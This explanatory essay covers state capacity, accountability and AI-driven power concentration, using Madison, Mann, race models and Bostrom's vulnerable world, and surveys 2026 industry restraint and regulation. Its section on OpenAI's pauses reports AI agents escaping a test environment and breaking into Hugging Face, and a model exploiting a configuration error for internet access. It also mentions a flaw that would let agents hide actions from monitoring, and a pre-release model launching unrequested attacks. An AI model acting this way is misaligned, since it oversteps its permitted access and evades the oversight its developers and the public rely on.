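# State power and accountability in the age of advanced AI

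## What are state capacity, accountability and concentrated power?

A state needs enough power to keep order, raise taxes and enforce its laws, and the people under it need some way to stop it from using that power against them. Political theorists have worked on this problem for centuries, and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may make it harder. Containing some of AI's dangers, such as developers racing to release systems before anyone knows whether they are safe, may require a capable state. But AI may also weaken ordinary people's influence over governments, part of which has come from governments needing them as soldiers, officials and taxpayers, by letting governments use machines instead.

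James Madison (1788) gave the classic statement of the problem in *The Federalist 51*, during the debate over ratifying the United States Constitution. He wrote that anyone framing a government of men over men must first "enable the government to controul the governed" and then "oblige it to controul itself". (Alexander Hamilton also claimed the essay, but internal evidence points to Madison.) Two centuries later, the political scientist Barry Weingast argued that a market needs a state strong enough to protect property and enforce contracts, but that such a state is also strong enough to take the property for itself. Weingast (1995), in *The Economic Role of Political Institutions*, sought a solution in limited government, meaning institutions that credibly commit the state to honour economic and political rights. The commitment has to be credible because a strong state's promise means little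 unless its rulers would suffer for breaking it. Weingast gave federalism much of the credit for the economic rise of England and the United States.

### State capacity

State capacity is a state's ability to carry out its decisions. It has four parts: information (learning what is happening), revenue (raising money), enforcement (making people follow the rules) and delivery (providing services). The sociologist Michael Mann (1984) observed in *The autonomous power of the state* that the modern Western state can store and recall a mass of information about everyone, tax income at source, enforce its will within the day almost anywhere in its territory, and directly support most of the population through state jobs, pensions and allowances. No state before about 1850 could tax people's income at source without their consent or that of their neighbours and kin.

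These abilities depend on one another. In *Statehood Without Capacity*, the economist Rok Spruk (2026) writes effective statehood as a function S(C, F, A, L), where C is central control over coercion, F the ability to raise and allocate money, A the ability to administer policy across the territory, and L the credibility of the legal order. S rises with each of the four, and its cross-derivatives are zero or positive, so a gain in any one ability raises S at least as much when the others are high as when they are low. Formal courts achieve little if nobody can enforce their judgments. Similarly, a tax office gains little from an excellent AI system for detecting evasion if it cannot collect the debts.

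Spruk also distinguishes state capacity from diplomatic recognition. A polity can have wide diplomatic support and still have too little capacity to govern, which he calls nominal statehood and illustrates with Palestine. Similarly, a government could sign a treaty on AI without having any inspectors able to apply it.

Legal credibility fits poorly on Spruk's list. It means that firms and households expect the state to keep its bargains, which a state does partly because something restrains it. If restraint is part of capacity, a lawless state is less capable by definition, which obscures the combination that worries people most about AI, a government that is very effective and answers to nobody. The bare definition (the ability to carry out decisions, good or bad) avoids this problem.

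### Infrastructural and despotic power

Mann explicitly separated infrastructural power from despotic power. Infrastructural power is the state's capacity to penetrate society and carry out its decisions throughout its territory, which is close to what later writers call state capacity. Despotic power is the range of actions that the state's elite can take without routine, institutionalised negotiation with groups in society. Mann illustrates the difference with a queen who has almost unlimited despotic power but little infrastructural power. She can have anyone at hand beheaded, but she has trouble reaching subjects who are out of sight.

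A state can be high or low on each dimension, which gives four combinations. Mann treated these combinations as ideal types that real states only approximate.

| | Low infrastructural power | High infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| **Low despotic power** | Feudal: medieval France | Bureaucratic: Great Britain |
| **High despotic power** | Imperial: ancient Rome | Authoritarian: the Soviet Union |

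A medieval king governed through nobles, clergy and towns, and these groups controlled the means of government. A Roman emperor had his own agents and faced few legal limits, but he needed other powerful groups to help him coordinate society. In a modern democracy, the tax office reaches every household, but the politicians in charge of it cannot kill their opponents or seize their property. The Soviet leadership also had this reach, but it faced far fewer limits on what it could do to its opponents.

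Mann observed that infrastructural power has grown over the long run, with a great push from industrialisation, while despotic power has risen and fallen without any trend. Non-despotic states existed in Mesopotamia before 3000 BC. So a more capable state does not have to become more despotic. But Mann did see a link at the margins. A state with more reach makes more binding rules, which raises the risk of despotic treatment for individuals and weak minorities, even in democracies.

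He also thought that despotism reduced a state's infrastructural reach. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union probably lost some of that reach by ruling despotically, since neither mobilised its society in the Second World War as fully as Britain did. One war is weak evidence for a general rule. But if the rule holds, it is because rulers who govern without consent get less cooperation, and AI matters here to the extent that it makes cooperation unnecessary.

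New administrative techniques can strengthen either the state or groups outside it, as Mann illustrates with literacy. Scribes in the temple storehouses of Mesopotamian city-states developed writing to keep accounts, and for a long time it supported the bureaucracies of empires. Around the start of the first millennium BC, simpler alphabets and parchment spread it to traders, village priests and small trading peoples, whose power came to rival that of the empires. Techniques have also passed from private firms to states. The Soviet state, for example, ran communications, surveillance and accounting systems much like those that capitalist firms had pioneered in the West. Private companies have built most of today's leading AI systems, but on Mann's account that alone does not determine who will gain from them.

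Power also comes from outside the state. In *The Sources of Social Power*, Mann distinguishes four sources: ideological (influence over what people believe), economic (control over production and wealth), military (control over organised violence) and political (the central authority to make rules for a territory). Actors often have one of these without the others. In Mann's example, General Motors controlled the assembly of cars but not the land around Detroit. Britain's forces could defeat Argentina in the Falklands but could not give the islands a political future. Much of the concern about AI is that one actor might acquire several of these sources at once, because the same systems can do office work, operate weapons and shape what people read.

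### Accountability to voters and between branches

Accountability means that those who hold power must explain its use to others who can correct, punish or remove them. A minister who answers a committee's questions is not accountable to that committee if it cannot impose a sanction, such as cutting a budget or forcing a resignation.

Madison called a "dependence on the people" the primary control on government, which in a republic means accountability to voters. He added that experience had taught the need for "auxiliary precautions", by which he meant accountability between branches of government. In his design, the members of each branch have as little say as possible in appointing the members of the others, and do not depend on the other branches for their pay. Each branch has the constitutional means to resist encroachment, and each officeholder has a personal motive to use them, so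 that one officeholder's ambition checks another's. Because the legislature tends to dominate in a republic, Madison would split it into two chambers with different modes of election. Federalism provides a further check. *Local Politics in Nations and Empires* (2024) points out that officials below the national level in federal republics owe their positions to local politics, which makes it harder for a national leader to bring them into line.

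Even attentive voters would not be enough on their own, since a majority with a common interest can oppress everyone else. Madison considered two remedies. The first was an authority independent of the majority, such as a hereditary ruler. He thought this precarious, because such an authority may adopt the majority's unjust aims or turn on both majority and minority. He preferred the second, a society with so many interests and sects that an oppressive majority would seldom form. His objection to the independent ruler applies equally to any small group that asks for overwhelming power over AI on the grounds that its intentions are good.

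### Formal checks, material dependence and structural alignment

Formal checks are limits on power that exist in rules, such as elections, court rulings and a legislature's control of spending. Material dependence is a ruler's need for people's work, taxes, military service or compliance, and it gives those people leverage whatever the rules say. When a president orders troops to fire on a crowd, a court may forbid it, which is a formal check. The president also depends on the troops to carry out the order, and if they refuse, no change in the law will solve that problem.

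*Sense-making about extreme power concentration*, a set of notes circulated among AI researchers, similarly sorts the existing limits on power into formal checks, checks on hard power (many actors have money, weapons or the ability to earn) and soft checks (people can get information, and truth is often more convincing than lies). Weakening any of these makes the others easier to weaken. Material dependence overlaps with the checks on hard power but is not the same. A rich landowner with a private army can restrain a king who has no use for him, whereas a conscript who owns nothing can restrain the king only because the army needs conscripts. Automation most directly threatens the conscript's kind of leverage. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, call the loss of this leverage "human redundancy". They mean a future in which AI takes over labour, economic activity,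 soldiering and law enforcement, so that people can no longer bargain by withholding any of them.

Formal checks need dependence behind them, because a court has no troops and relies on others to carry out its rulings. Dependence also needs formal checks, because they help citizens act together against a ruler who oversteps. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, used game theory to treat the policing of rights as a coordination problem, in which each citizen's best choice depends on what they expect others to do. Citizens can restrain a ruler if enough of them resist at once, but resisting alone is risky, and different groups want different things. The ruler can exploit this by abusing one group and sharing the proceeds with another. A clear rule, such as a fixed election date, helps because everyone can see when the ruler has broken it and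 can expect others to react. On Weingast's account, democracy is stable only where the limits are self-enforcing, meaning that officials find it in their own interest to respect them.

Structural alignment is an arrangement of institutions and dependencies under which rulers keep power only by serving a large part of the population. The word "alignment" is borrowed from AI research, where an aligned system reliably pursues the goals its users or makers intend. A ruler who needs only his generals and a few oil engineers may treat them very well, but he does not meet the definition, because he can keep power without serving the rest of the country. Structural alignment also does not make rulers just. It protects groups large enough to affect a ruler's survival, so a small minority may still need the courts.

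### What counts as AI-driven power concentration

Power concentration is a shift of control over important decisions to one actor or a small group, leaving most people unable to contest it. Power is already quite concentrated. According to *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. But over two billion live in electoral democracies, and no company earns as much as 1% of world output. Writers on AI have tried to define a much more extreme case, and two current definitions differ on which events would count.

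Stead and Hobbs, writing in the online newsletter Governing Transformative AI, base their definition of concentrated power on Max Weber's idea of power as the ability to get one's way despite resistance. They set three conditions. AI must enable a single actor or small group to acquire power, that actor or group must use the power to severely disempower a majority of people, and the disempowerment must become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. 80,000 Hours uses a shorter test, which is whether a small number of people make all of the important decisions about the future.

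Deliberate seizure of power can satisfy either definition. Stead and Hobbs list coups, hacked AI systems and AI systems made loyal to particular people as routes. 80,000 Hours discusses the same routes, but adds that capturing one government would not be enough by itself, since no government today makes all the important decisions.

Gradual drift is harder to classify. 80,000 Hours clearly counts it as concentration of power, because wealth and influence could flow to a few people without a coup. Stead and Hobbs also allow for a slow build-up of advantage and list large-scale loss of labour income among the harms. But their definition requires an actor who exercises power over others, and it is not clear how it applies if competition pushes most people aside without anyone intending it. A useful question for such cases, from the *Sense-making* notes, is whether any actor is consciously trying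 to bring the concentration about. The answer will often be "partly". In a fictional scenario from 80,000 Hours, the executives of an AI company could seize control of the council that governs American AI development but have no need to, because their systems already draft its proposals and filter its information.

Definitions of concentrated power differ most on whether it must be irreversible. Stead and Hobbs include entrenchment in their definition, so an AI-backed dictatorship that fell after ten years would not qualify. 80,000 Hours treats entrenchment as a likely consequence, because the powerful would probably use AI to keep their position, but it counts power as concentrated before anyone knows whether they will succeed. The stricter definition picks out the worst outcomes, but it is a poor guide to when to act, because the strongest evidence that an arrangement cannot be reversed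 comes after people have tried and failed to reverse it.

Neither source specifies how small the group must be, and they count different things. Stead and Hobbs count "actors", which can be companies or whole countries, as in their example of one economy far outgrowing the rest of the world. 80,000 Hours counts individuals, so a dominant country would qualify only if a handful of people controlled it. The organization also excludes from its profile cases in which AI systems themselves end up with the power, though it acknowledges that the boundary is not clear-cut.

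Both definitions are global in scope, so they are very demanding when applied to a single state. A government that used AI to escape its citizens' control but left other countries alone might meet neither definition, and it would still be a disaster for the people living under it. The general definition of power concentration covers that case.

Strengthening a state for the age of AI therefore means weighing two failures. A state may be too weak to coordinate developers, because it cannot see what they are doing or cannot make them stop, even when each would stop if the others did. Or it may be too strong to correct, because its rulers can carry out whatever they decide and no longer need the votes, work or obedience of anyone who might object. Both failures can occur in the same state, because Mann's two dimensions are separate. For example, a government that cannot inspect a data centre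 may still be able to imprison its critics.

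## Which AI problems might need a strong state?

Most arguments for giving a state more power over AI concern either developers who release systems too early because they are racing each other, or individuals who might use AI to do enormous harm. Racing developers may help cause a disaster that all of them want to avoid, while the second problem involves a few people who want the disaster. The state needs different abilities to deal with each problem.

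### A race between two developers

Suppose two companies are each building a powerful AI system. Each can be careless, or it can be careful by testing its system thoroughly and holding it back if it fails. If both are careful, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one is careless, it reaches the market first and gets 4, while the careful company gets 1. If both are careless, neither gains a lead, the risk of an accident goes up, and each gets 2. These numbers are illustrative.

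| | B is careful | B is careless |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A is careless** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A gains 1 by being careless whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B is careful, and 2 instead of 1 if B is careless. The same holds for B, so both companies end up with 2 when they could have had 3. This is a coordination problem, in which each party acts on its own interest and all of them end up with a result they like less than one they could have reached together. Game theorists call this version a prisoner's dilemma. Promises do not solve it, because each company still gains 1 by breaking its promise.

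A state can change the payoffs by fining careless companies. If the fine is F and the chance of catching a careless company is p, the expected penalty is pF, and carelessness is unprofitable once pF is more than 1, the gain from being careless. A fine of 2 works only if the chance of detection is above 50%. If inspectors catch one careless company in ten, the fine has to be more than 10, which a company may be unable to pay. So a law that deters carelessness in a country with good inspectors could fail in a country with poor ones.

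Inspectors also have to be accurate. If they wrongly fine careful companies with probability f, the deterrent shrinks to (p − f)F, because being careful no longer fully protects a company from fines. With a fine of 2, a 70% chance of catching a careless company and a 30% chance of wrongly fining a careful one, the deterrent is only 0.8, so companies still gain by being careless. Information and enforcement are therefore the parts of state capacity that matter most. A fine also does little if the winner of the race gains a lasting hold on the market before a court can act. In that case the state needs the power to block a release in advance.

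### More rivals, and better-informed rivals

The two-company game ignores differences in skill. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) includes them in a model where n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions lower it, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

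A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum μ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is small, a team can easily overtake a more skilled rival by dropping its precautions.

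Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − s(1 − e) = se, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut only makes its own AI more dangerous, so the expected loss is ε/n. Every team therefore chooses the level of safety at which the gain and loss are equal, s = μ/(en), or 1 if the formula gives more than 1.

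More rivals therefore mean less safety. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose s = 1/2, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. Each team in a crowded race is unlikely to win by being careful, so it has less to lose by taking risks. Lowering enmity to e = 0.5 cuts the chance of disaster to zero with two teams and to 60% with five.

Risk-taking also depends on what teams know about each other. If all capabilities are public, the most capable team always wins, but its lead limits how careful it can be. Call its lead over the second team Δ. To overtake a leader whose safety is s, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, for a payoff of about s − Δ. By staying behind, it gets s(1 − e). The two payoffs are equal when s = Δ/e, and if the leader is any safer than that, the second team gains by overtaking it. So a leader with a narrow lead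 takes large risks. In a third version, each team knows only its own capability, and the weaker teams take the most risks.

Putting μ = 2 and e = 1 into the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues gives these chances of disaster:

| | Teams know nothing | Each team knows its own capability | Every capability is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Five teams** | 60% | 67% | 67% |

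Ignorance is always safest in the model, but the other results have exceptions. If teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, adding rivals reduces the danger because the winner is less likely to be unskilled. At e = 0.5 and μ = 5, for example, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. When skill matters little and enmity is low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

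These percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes a single decisive winner, a single choice of safety level and no regulator, and real companies may find that some safety work improves their products. But the direction of the effects is still useful to a government. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, which would slow the race but leave fewer groups in control of AI. Their result about knowledge also suggests that a regulator should be careful about publishing how far each company has got, since a company that is barely ahead may respond by cutting its precautions. Keeping that information confidential would avoid giving rivals anything new to react to.

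### Bostrom's vulnerable world

A race is dangerous even when nobody wants to cause harm. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) considers a wider set of dangers, including some from people who intend harm. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and we cannot put a ball back once we have drawn it.

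Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing even crimes that almost everyone condemns, there is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so harmed them badly. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false.

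Nick Bostrom's main example in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" is an atomic bomb that anyone could make. A real one takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom supposes instead that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough. A ban on nuclear physics might have delayed the discovery, but somebody would have worked it out or leaked it, and nobody can remove all the glass and metal from the world. If even a tiny fraction of people wanted to destroy a city, many cities would be destroyed.

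Bostrom sorts vulnerabilities into four types:

| Type | What goes wrong | Example | What might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs made from household materials | Preventive policing in every country |
| **2a** | A few powerful actors have strong reasons to do something devastating | A nuclear war in which whoever strikes first is safe | Global governance |
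| **2b** | A great many actors each do slight damage that adds up to devastation | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Regulation, with global governance to stop countries from opting out |
| **0** | A technology has a hidden danger, and even well-coordinated actors go ahead | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet | More caution, if others do not rush in |

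The AI race fits type 2a best. Bostrom imagines that the scientists of the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb, had calculated a 1% chance that a test would ignite the atmosphere and needed ten more years to be sure. They might have gone ahead anyway for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first. The worry that AI systems could help almost anyone make a biological weapon fits type 1.

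Bostrom considers four ways of making a vulnerable world stable. The first is to restrict technology. Stopping all technological progress would be unrealistic and extremely damaging, but governments could slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, which would at least give them more time. The second is to change people's motives. This does little against type 1 vulnerabilities, because one willing person may be enough to cause mass destruction. Bostrom suggests that halving the number of people who want mass destruction might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%.

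That leaves preventive policing and global governance. Deterrence does not work on people who do not care about being caught, so the state has to stop them while they are still preparing. Bostrom illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI examines the recordings, and officials look into anything suspicious. He calculates that if the system cost about $140 per person per year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1% of world output. Global governance would deal with states that refused to police their own people, and with dangers from states themselves, which domestic policing cannot prevent.

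Bostrom also argues that waiting for clear evidence could be a mistake, because a surveillance system takes years to build, whereas a dangerous discovery could spread in hours or days. A state could build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off, though he admits that even this would make oppression more likely. He doesn't decide whether the benefits outweigh the harms, and says that such a system could protect despots from rebellion. His argument supports only the power to stop acts that almost everyone condemns, but a state could use its surveillance cameras to catch protest organisers as easily as bomb-makers.

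How much of this applies to AI depends partly on who can run the most capable systems. Bostrom's argument for watching everyone is strongest when the dangerous materials are widely available. He notes that narrower measures can give partial protection against particular dangers. For example, he suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that people would not need their own machines. Similarly, as long as only a few companies can build and run the most capable AI, a state can supervise those companies without monitoring everyone else. This approach becomes much less effective if anyone can freely download equally capable models.

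In his argument about numbers, he also treats the wish to cause mass death as roughly independent of the ability to do it. If people who want to kill millions are usually bad at biology, the world is safer than his argument implies. AI could remove that protection by giving them the skill they lack.

### Voluntary restraint in 2026

In late July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They argued that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down on its own. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing down, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* includes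 the text and a later count of 1,224 signatures. Axios compared the companies' situation to a problem from game theory in its 2026 headline, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

Signing a letter is easy, so the companies' actions when restraint put them at a disadvantage are better evidence. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will have in place as its models become more capable. Semafor reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and that it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is close to what Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts, in which a leader can be careful only in proportion to its lead.

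OpenAI has stopped voluntarily twice. In July its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August the company paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety work, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026) reported that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that he believed no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer.

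OpenAI paused training a second time in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

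These pauses count against the simplest version of the race, in which no company ever holds back. But both followed failures in OpenAI's own systems, so the company had its own reasons to stop, and it alone decided when it was safe to start again. Outsiders had only partial information. Earlier in the year, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

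Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed going further in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate its pace, and for governments to cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for others, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. A company can let evaluators in on its own because doing so need not slow it down. A company that slows down alone falls behind its competitors, and Amodei left that step to agreement among several companies or countries.

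At the end of September, executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the document imposes no penalties, names no agency to supervise compliance and does not specify what auditors must test. The lack of penalties makes F zero in the two-company game, so better auditing can deter companies only if bad results become public and customers or investors react.

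The Accord has become more specific since then. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said that the companies would hire their auditors by the end of 2026, have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have their board committees review compliance by the same date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Outsiders will be able to see whether the companies meet these dates, but there will still be no penalty for missing them.

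### What governments can do now

A government may lack either a law or the experts to apply it. Even if it has both, it may never use them.

The European Union has strong legal authority. Since August 2026, its AI Act has allowed the European Commission to demand documents from the providers of general-purpose AI models, evaluate the models, and call on a company to restrict or withdraw one. The Commission can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a company in a race gains more from carelessness than the maximum fine, the fine alone will not deter it, even if it is certain to be caught. The power to take a model off the market is a stronger deterrent, but to use it well, the Commission needs staff who can judge whether a model is dangerous.

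The UK government's AI Security Institute, by contrast, has technical experts but no legal power to demand access to models. It tests some of the most advanced models before release. In September 2026 it reported on a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, running without some of its usual safeguards. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside its task. The institute relies on companies agreeing to supply their models, and a company that disliked its findings could stop doing so.

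The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI. In June 2026 the president ordered a voluntary scheme under which the government examines the most advanced models before release (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). Yet the federal government has also used its legal powers against AI companies. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers after officials decided that its capabilities were similar to those of Anthropic's models.

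These were among the clearest uses of state power over AI in 2026, and the suspension did not require an AI law. Governments can evidently act quickly when they already have a legal tool and believe the danger is real. But Congress designed export controls to govern what foreigners can obtain, and these controls do not set a safety standard for models used at home.

The federal government is still in the early stages of using its other powers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has opened an investigation of several AI companies and is likely to compel executives to testify and hand over documents, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). A new group of senior officials, the Super Intelligence Force, is considering how existing liability laws could apply to AI.

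Controls on the export of AI chips show how enforcement can fall short of the law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how Chinese developers could rent computing power on restricted chips in other countries' data centres until the Commerce Department issued a rule against the practice in November. Licensing records showed that by May the department had also approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers, including companies now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, though none had shipped by then. The government already had the authority to refuse those licences, so more legal power would not by itself have changed the outcome.

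Congress is considering stronger powers in the AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill. It would require companies to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days and to keep the ability to shut down their systems. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown. Penalties would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

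A company that earned more than $730 million a year from a system would take in more each day than the ordinary penalty. The bill also leaves a gap, because it applies only to systems that a company offers to others and to incidents outside structured testing. Lawmakers introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, which began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

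A second bill, the FRONTIER Act, would cover transparency, audits and incident reporting. As introduced, it would have stopped US states from adding their own requirements in these areas. Lau and colleagues report that one of its authors is rewriting it to override only weaker state laws and to add audit requirements for AI systems that help build new AI systems. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but the president is still a Republican. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) therefore treats the scope and timing of any new law as uncertain.

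Meanwhile, US states have made their own AI rules, and the federal government has tried to hold them back. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), a December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a weaker law before any court had ruled on the suits against it. A Utah legislator plans to reintroduce a bill that would make AI companies publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems, and he thinks even a three-year ban on state rules would be far too long (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard and complains more broadly that they are too slow.

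### Could companies govern themselves?

Industry standards might work better than regulation if governments are slow and companies understand the technology better. Mondaq makes a version of this argument for independent audits, saying that detailed technical rules could quickly go out of date. A careful company can use standards to work out what to do. But in the two-company game, each company already knows how to be careful, and is careless because it gains from being careless. A standard changes that only if a customer, an insurer or a court makes it costly to ignore.

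Liability law could provide the deterrent. If victims can sue, p becomes the chance that they win and F the damages, and no regulator has to approve anything in advance. Liability works well for harms that a company can pay for, but badly for catastrophes, because a company can't lose more than everything it has. If an accident that killed ten thousand people would already bankrupt a company, liability gives it no extra reason to avoid one that would kill ten million. Liability also needs courts that can obtain evidence and make companies pay, so it replaces some of a regulator's work but still requires a capable state.

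The political economist Elinor Ostrom offered a more hopeful precedent in *Governing the Commons* (1990). She studied fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems that their users had managed for long periods, sometimes centuries, without selling them off or handing them to the state. The successful groups usually had clear membership, a say in the rules, monitors who answered to the users, penalties that began small, and cheap ways to settle disputes.

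Frontier AI has some of these features. It has few leading companies, and they deal with each other repeatedly. Repetition can lead both companies to be careful even in the two-company game. Suppose each company is careful until the other is careless, and is careless in every round after that. A company that stays careful gets 3 in every round, while one that turns careless gets 4 once and 2 in each later round. Staying careful is then the better choice if a company values each round at least half as much as the one before it.

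But this requires each company to notice when another cheats, and to expect the game to continue. Companies guard their training methods closely, and a company that expects the first very powerful AI to settle the race has little reason to care about later rounds. Ostrom's fishermen also suffered if they ruined the fishery, whereas much of the harm from AI could fall on people who have no say in the companies' rules. Companies could still govern themselves in some areas, such as sharing information about security flaws. Agreeing to slow down is harder, and they might need a government's permission even to do that, since competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

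### Captured regulators and racing states

Another objection is that a regulator may come to serve the companies it regulates. Large companies can afford compliance costs that ruin small ones, so they may welcome strict rules. Baker Botts reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to obtain regulations that protect them from competition. A regulator may also depend on the companies for technical knowledge and future staff.

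One case in the enforcement of the chip controls gives some reason to worry about capture, though it does not prove it. According to a New York Times investigation summarised by Lau and colleagues, Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a large customer of the chipmaker Nvidia, for suspected smuggling until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case then went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure, and in November it put Megaspeed on its list of restricted companies.

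The risk of regulatory capture is a reason to design regulation carefully. Rules can spare small companies. The Kill Switch Act, for example, would cover only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. If states can keep stricter laws, a company has to win over more than one regulator. Companies still have influence when the government leaves them alone. Under the White House Accord, they hire their own auditors.

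The objection that the state may itself be in the race is harder to answer. The president set up the Super Intelligence Force to "ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", and the same body will report on AI's risks. A government that wants its companies to win has a reason not to examine their methods too closely. Bostrom recalls that when physicists persuaded the US government to take nuclear fission seriously, it set out to build the bomb as fast as it could. Many of the scientists had joined the project because they feared a Nazi bomb, but they carried on after Germany's defeat. The Soviet Union had its own bomb four years after the war.

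The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model could be countries as well as companies. A government that merged its developers into one national project would reduce the number of teams at home, but the remaining teams would be countries, which may have more enmity toward each other than companies do. Stopping that race takes an agreement between states or an authority above them. Such an agreement still requires state capacity, because a government cannot credibly promise that its developers will hold back if it does not know what they are doing.

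But state capacity could also make the race worse unless something restrains the governments that have it. Bostrom notes that the bloodiest wars between states depended on how good modern governments had become at collecting taxes, conscripting soldiers and spreading propaganda.

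## Why have states answered to large populations?

Modern wars required taxes and soldiers, which made governments depend on the people who supplied them. Many social scientists think this dependence helps explain why rulers began to answer to large populations, and why ordinary people gained votes, rights and public services. History only partly supports this claim, because rulers who needed people sometimes forced them to obey instead of bargaining with them.

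### Taxes

A ruler can try to seize the money he needs, but people will hide their property, move it abroad or rebel. The sociologist Charles Tilly (1990) argued in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* that European rulers who needed money for wars therefore had to bargain with the people who held it. In return for taxes, rulers accepted assemblies, courts and limits on what they could demand.

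These bargains depended on how easily people could keep their wealth from their rulers. Dutch merchants could move their money, so their rulers had to treat them carefully. Russian peasants could not move their fields, and the tsars raised revenue and recruits through landlords who controlled the peasants by force. So even in Tilly's account, the need for revenue led to representation in some places and harsher control in others.

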